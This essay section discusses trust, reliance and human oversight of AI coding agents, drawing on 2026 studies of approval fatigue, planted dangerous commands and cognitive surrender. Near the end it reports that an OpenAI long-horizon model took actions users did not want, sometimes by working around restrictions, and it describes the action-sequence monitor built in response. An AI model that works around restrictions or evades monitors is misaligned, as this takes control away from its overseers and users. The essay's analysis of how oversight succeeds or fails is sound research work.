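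They also insist that trust always concerns a "contract", something specific that the person expects the system to do, and that researchers should state it. This helps with E, because her trust is accurate if the contract is that 96% of the agent's changes will be sound, but far too high if it is that almost no faults will reach customers. The agent can't fulfil the second contract alone, because it also depends on her reviews. Since Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness as a property of the AI model, their scheme would need to add the review as a second trustee to describe her mistake fully.

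### What should the company do about each developer?

B's belief needs correcting. His manager could tell him the fault rate, or have him review 100 changes and count the faults he finds. D needs the same correction, but less urgently, because the rule protects the team in the meantime. The company should correct his belief before it relaxes the rule.

Telling C the fault rate wouldn't help, because she already knows it. If her deadline doesn't justify skipping reviews, the company could postpone it, give some of her other work to someone else, or buy a tool that makes reviews quicker. During busy periods, it could also limit the agent to changes where a fault would cost less than $1,000, which aren't worth a $30 review anyway.

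E needs an accurate idea of how many faults she catches in review, and the company may also want to improve her reviews. If it can't improve them for work where a fault would cost $50,000, it should not give that work to the agent. Lowering E's opinion of the agent would be a mistake, because her opinion is right.

A company that uses only one definition could easily choose the wrong remedy. Suppose it defines over-reliance as the result of excessive trust and sees that B and C both merge changes without reading them. It might send both on a course about the limits of AI, which would help B but take a day that C needed for her deadline.

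The European Union's AI Act raises a similar problem. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026. The company that provides a high-risk AI system must enable the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias. The article doesn't mention trust, but it does cover monitoring and control, because overseers must also be able to monitor the system, override its output and stop it.

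These requirements don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). An agent that writes ordinary business software probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but the people who oversee a system that assesses asylum applications could resemble any of the five developers.

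Being aware of automation bias might help overseers like B and D, who overrate the system. It would do little for someone like C. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees knew they were not evaluating low-priority work from AI, and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Awareness also wouldn't help someone like E, who expects the system to be wrong 4% of the time and overrates her own reviews.

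Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for placing the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, when the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many of the causes, including workload and training. They argue that deployers have a similar duty because the Act requires them to choose competent overseers and support them, although that provision doesn't name automation bias. They also warn that measures against over-reliance could go too far and lead overseers to discount good output. A general warning about the agent would reach A as well as B, and she might start rejecting sound changes.

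### Is the disagreement only about words?

An obvious objection to comparing these verdicts is that they make no difference to what the company should do once we know what each developer believes, how much each one checks and how well the checks work. Two researchers could agree on all of that and still disagree about whether D "overtrusts" the agent. Paaßen and colleagues note that researchers could avoid some of the conceptual awkwardness by speaking of reliance on AI instead of trust in it.

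The objection is correct about a study that reports belief, behaviour and oversight separately. But a definition also affects what researchers decide to measure. If they think trust excludes checking, they have little reason to ask D what he believes, because he reviews the agent's work and so, by their definition, doesn't trust it. Researchers who define trust as an attitude to the agent may never ask E how much her reviews catch. Changing the label later can't recover the missing answers.

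Trust and reliance usually go together, so someone might also doubt that the distinctions matter much in practice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes experiments in which the correlation between people's trust in an AI assistant and how often they switched to its advice was between about 0.80 and 0.95. These figures are high partly because the researchers grouped the interactions by level of trust and compared the groups. Averaging over many people hides anyone like C, who relies on a system more than she trusts it, and anyone like D, who does the opposite.

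Outside research, people often have only one word for several different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers users who treat AI systems as human, trust them or rely on them. An expert who rates this risk as serious might have any of these in mind. The global survey's finding that 54% are wary about trusting AI is ambiguous in a similar way.

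Even legal scholars who study the subject can move from one meaning to another. In the preprint of their article, Laux and Ruschemeier describe automation bias as a tendency to "overly and unjustifiably trust" an automated system's suggestions. In the published version, it is a tendency to "overly accept" them. D fits only the preprint's description, and C may fit only the published one.

Depending on the definition, 20%, 40% or 60% of these five developers overtrust the agent, and anywhere from none to all of them over-rely on it. Each figure is accurate under its definition, but a reader who saw only one would not know how many of the developers need better information, more time or a better way to review code.

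A court or regulator has to decide whether someone broke a rule, so it can't avoid the problem by reporting several numbers. Laux and Ruschemeier think that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, and suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the timing of overseers' decisions. For the five developers, such records would show that B and C merged changes within seconds of receiving them, but not which of the two had misjudged the agent and which had run out of time. They also wouldn't indicate that anything was wrong with D or E.

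## How do people and companies oversee AI agents they rely on?

The five developers are invented, but real users of AI agents leave records of what they delegate, approve and interrupt. In 2026 researchers and AI companies published several sets of these records. Most cover only behaviour, but a few also cover what people believe about the AI, what they say they would delegate, or whether their checks catch problems. The sets therefore support different claims about trust.

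### Twenty professionals and one agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same assignment with the same coding agent. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. All 20 said what they were thinking as they worked.

The assignment came from a real hiring test for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The dataset doesn't record who left, as the brief stated. If no one intervenes, the agent invents a substitute for the missing information, then predicts that substitute from the same data it used to invent it. The resulting model looks at least 90% accurate but provides no information about which employees will leave.

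Ma and colleagues rated how much each person left to the agent. People who stayed more involved finished less of the assignment (a rank correlation of −0.59) but understood the result better (0.73). Two designers with little data-science experience finished the whole assignment, then scored zero on questions about their own model. Real applicants had several days for the assignment, so the study's 30-minute limit probably made this trade-off worse.

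The researchers also conclude, on weaker evidence, that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. People who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others scored 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 built a circular one, and none of the 11 noticed. People who spent the half-hour exploring the data without building a model could not make this mistake, so delegation may have led to more invalid models partly because it helped more people get as far as building one.

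Experts scrutinised the agent's work more than novices did. Only four participants gave the agent critical guidance during review, and all four were experts by their own ratings of their data-science skills. But four of the six experts who built a model built a circular one, as did seven of the nine novices. Another expert handed the work to several subagents and ran out of time before he could read the result. These results are a caution for companies that make experienced staff responsible for review. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on their junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

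### What people said and what they did

Before the session, participants answered four questions about their trust in AI for data science, their trust in AI without human oversight, and their comfort with delegating ordinary and high-stakes tasks. Ma and colleagues combined the answers into a trust score. The score therefore mixes an attitude toward AI with willingness to delegate to it, and the question about oversight comes close to an independence definition of trust. Answers to the four questions were fairly consistent with one another (an alpha of 0.82), but 20 people are too few to show that these distinctions don't matter.

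People with higher trust scores were more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid.

One designer had the lowest trust score of all but still delegated the implementation because she didn't know how to do it herself. She read the agent's output but admitted that she couldn't really pick out problems, and her notebook scored 38% for validity. She relied on the agent without trusting it and didn't know enough to monitor it usefully.

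Participants had also described how involved they usually are when they work with AI. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The experts' descriptions were about right on average. The task was unfamiliar to the novices, which may explain much of the gap, but companies often want to know how their staff will handle unfamiliar tasks.

The gap is a problem for studies of willingness. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students, judged AI answers about videos and chose whether they would delegate a similar task in future. The researchers rightly treat this choice as intended delegation. It is closer than a log of clicks to willingness as Mayer and colleagues defined it, but people might delegate quite differently in practice.

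Visible checks can also give a misleading picture of oversight. When Dissanayake and colleagues studied programmers working with a coding agent, they planted a defect and asked whether each test or inspection produced any evidence about the defect. One participant ran the tests provided and assumed the code was correct when they passed. Another had the agent write the tests. A manager who counted tests would credit both with oversight, although the second had left part of the checking to the agent itself.

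### Approving less and interrupting more

A laboratory study of twenty people can't show how oversight changes over months of ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a much larger set of records, from users of its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before it acts, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%.

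Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

A user who approves an agent's actions one by one can refuse a bad action before it happens, so she rarely has to interrupt. If she switches to automatic approval, she gives up that control but can still watch the agent and stop it partway through. Fewer approvals and more interruptions therefore suggest that people changed how they oversee the agent, and they may not have trusted it any more than before. Interrupting isn't equivalent to approving in advance, because it can prevent further mistakes but comes too late to prevent one the agent has already made, such as deleting a file.

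Anthropic also interprets the figures this way, which is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic reports the two rates separately, so we can't tell whether the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from other users at the start.

Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. When Claude classified a sample of them, only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the mix is the same for new and experienced users, interruptions to correct or inform the agent occur in about 1.6% of turns for new users and 2.9% for experienced ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data,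 saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflects a "steady accumulation of trust". But it measured behaviour, and acknowledges that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Applying Lee and See's definition would require knowing what these users think of the agent, while applying an independence definition would require knowing whether they would still use it if they couldn't interrupt it. A definition that includes monitoring and control fits the records best, since a user may approve everything because she is confident that she can stop the agent in time.

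People may also intervene less because an agent makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less to correct even if they watch it as closely as ever. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Some oversight begins when the agent asks the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. A user who waits for these questions depends on the agent both to do the work and to recognise when it needs help. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

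### How much does an approval catch?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless and useful.

A better test is to plant a request that a reviewer should refuse. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more requests. If fatigue explains this drop, a request worth reviewing early in a session may not be worth reviewing later, as with the tired code reviewer.

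The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose and may have read less carefully than they would have at their jobs. People who got through 50 requests may also have clicked fast from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the difference. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

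Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. They evidently don't approve everything out of habit. But a rejected plan may have been sound and just not what the user wanted, so the rejection rate measures how often people exercise control, not how many faults they catch. And reviewing a plan protects the user only if the agent then follows it.

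A tester who approves a dangerous command might trust the agent, be bored, or assume that a research company wouldn't let anything bad happen. The experiment measures how well people oversee an agent, but we can't tell from it which of these explains the failures. It does show that a company shouldn't describe its agents as well supervised just because a person approved each action.

### Adopting an answer without scrutiny

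People who oversee agents often have to judge a claim, such as an agent's report that its change is safe. Two sets of experiments from 2026 examine what people do with an AI's answer that may be wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly, at random. This helps test whether people scrutinise the assistant's answers, because those who do should follow the right ones more often than the wrong ones.

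*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which people who consulted an AI assistant when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither paying people for accuracy nor putting them under time pressure eliminated the pattern. The 2026 paper also reports five new experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

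In the first four experiments in which people could use AI, they had to ask for its advice, but in the last the advice appeared automatically. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2, nothing at stake | 812 in all | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | | 21% | 2% |
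| 3, nothing at stake | 843 in all | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | | 41% | 8% |
| 4, nothing at stake | 853 in all | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | | 39% | 7% |

The effect is large and consistent. In experiment 2, with nothing at stake, people with AI were right only 10% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it, but their average confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had no obvious way to know that beforehand. The researchers found that several leading models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. Someone used to those models could reasonably expect a good answer, much as developer B behaves sensibly given his false belief about the coding agent. The experiments show that people followed bad advice and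 became confident in it, but not that doing so was a bad policy for someone who usually gets good advice.

Money made people somewhat more careful. When it was at stake, they gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In experiment 2, people with access to AI were right 17% of the time when money was at stake, up from 10% when it wasn't, but they still lost between six and seven cents per answer on average. They also asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4.

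The experiments measured behaviour (asking, answering and declining) and people's confidence in their own answers. Confidence is relevant to overtrust, in the sense of expecting too much, at least for people who adopted the AI's answer as their own. The rounds with money are close to the measure of risk-taking that Mayer and colleagues recommended. A person answering from memory had little to check the AI's answer against, so she made herself vulnerable without much ability to monitor, though only ten cents was at stake.

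Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, whereas these participants seemed to hand over the judgement entirely. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that obscure questions, low stakes and a badly performing model limit what it shows. They didn't test safeguards such as source links or uncertainty labels. The participants also didn't supervise an agent over many steps, which would give them more chances to notice a problem but also more to keep track of.

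### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi claim that it does. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026 with no new data, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. An agent does many things quickly and asks its user to approve them while she is trying to get her own work done.
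2. She can't examine everything, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes.
3. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the skill and the awareness of the situation that she would need to spot a problem.
4. If developers train agents on users' approvals, hasty approvals teach the agents to produce whatever hasty people approve.

The first two steps have the best support. Mitchell and her co-authors cite interviews with developers and reports of approval fatigue, and the testers who refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests are consistent with that evidence. Long before AI agents existed, human-factors researchers reported that workload affected complacency in similar ways.

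The third step mostly extends older or indirect findings. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which automating more of a job leaves the operator with less practice for the rare moments when they have to take over. Mitchell and her co-authors add self-reports from people who use AI, and a study of essay writers in which those using a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. They call that study initial evidence, and it concerned writing rather than review.

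*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who used generative AI on mathematics problems spent less time studying and retained less knowledge. The paper contrasts generative AI with calculators, which take over a small part of a problem but leave the student to reason through the rest. The finding is worrying for junior developers who learn their trade with an agent. But failing to learn a skill differs from forgetting one, and the students weren't overseeing an agent's work.

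A company could test the third step directly by planting faults for its reviewers to find, once now and once a year later, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who still write most of their own code. Mitchell and her co-authors don't cite a study like this. Heavy exposure is a reason to do one, since people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to another report by Anthropic.

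The fourth step is a warning about what could happen. Mitchell and her co-authors themselves call the feedback loop "potential".

Some findings suggest instead that people adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more than new users, and users reject many of its plans. The paper considers this objection but argues that agents differ from earlier tools such as search engines, because users must authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds, and that agents are improving too fast for adaptation to keep up. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it is a prediction, and long-term measurements of reviewers would be more convincing. The rise in interruptions doesn't refute the paper either. Users who no longer approve each action may need to interrupt more because more goes wrong.

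The recommendations should be judged separately. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers to make overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, and to group related actions for review together. They want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff, have staff do some work without AI, and keep reviewers separate from whoever benefits if the work is approved. They also suggest planting known errors for reviewers to find, which a company could do even if it doubted the rest of the argument, because the results would show whether its reviewers were getting worse.

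The paper acknowledges that these measures have drawbacks. Tracking how quickly reviewers approve things is workplace surveillance, and an employer might use the data to judge performance. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder. Several of the proposals are new, and the paper doesn't test how well they work together.

None of this is primarily about trust. A reviewer could trust an agent less every month and still become worse at finding its faults. If her employer then asked how much she trusts it, her answer would be falsely reassuring.

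### OpenAI's paused model

Companies also have to decide how far to rely on agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives an unusually detailed example. It describes a model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took actions its users had not wanted, sometimes by working around restrictions. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, made changes and later restored limited access.

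OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model further, partly to help it remember instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions, because steps that look acceptable individually may not look acceptable together. If the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can also see more of what the model has done.

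On the 1995 model, better memory for instructions is an improvement in ability, so it could justify more trust. The monitor and the limit on access reduce what OpenAI stands to lose, so they could work through the bridging mechanism, without any increase in trust. OpenAI restored access after making both kinds of change, so we can't tell from that decision alone whether its trust rose or oversight made up for the lack of it.

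OpenAI tested its safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running them again with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is evidence about the quality of oversight, though OpenAI gives no numbers and did the judging itself. It also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. That good record reflects both the model and the monitor, just as a coding agent's record reflects both the agent and its reviewer when the reviewer quietly fixes the agent's faults.

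The arrangement could also have the same problem as permission requests. If most alarms are false, users may learn to dismiss them, but if OpenAI makes the monitor less sensitive, it may miss more real problems. OpenAI says it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. It doesn't say how often users override the monitor or how often they are right to, and those figures would be the most useful for judging the human part of the oversight.

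OpenAI soon had reason to be more cautious after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early signs that another forthcoming model might have dangerous cyber capabilities. In August, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was further strengthening its monitoring, training and containment.

OpenAI could measure how much the retraining and the monitor each contributed by running the same situations with the old and the retrained model, each with and without the monitor, on isolated systems where neither model could do harm. Suppose the old model misbehaved in 40 of 100 runs without the monitor. If the retrained model misbehaved in 38 runs without the monitor, but only two unwanted actions got through with it, the monitor would account for nearly all of the improvement, and OpenAI would have little reason to trust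 the model more. If the retrained model misbehaved in only three runs without the monitor, OpenAI would be justified in trusting it more, and the monitor would matter mainly for the remaining failures.
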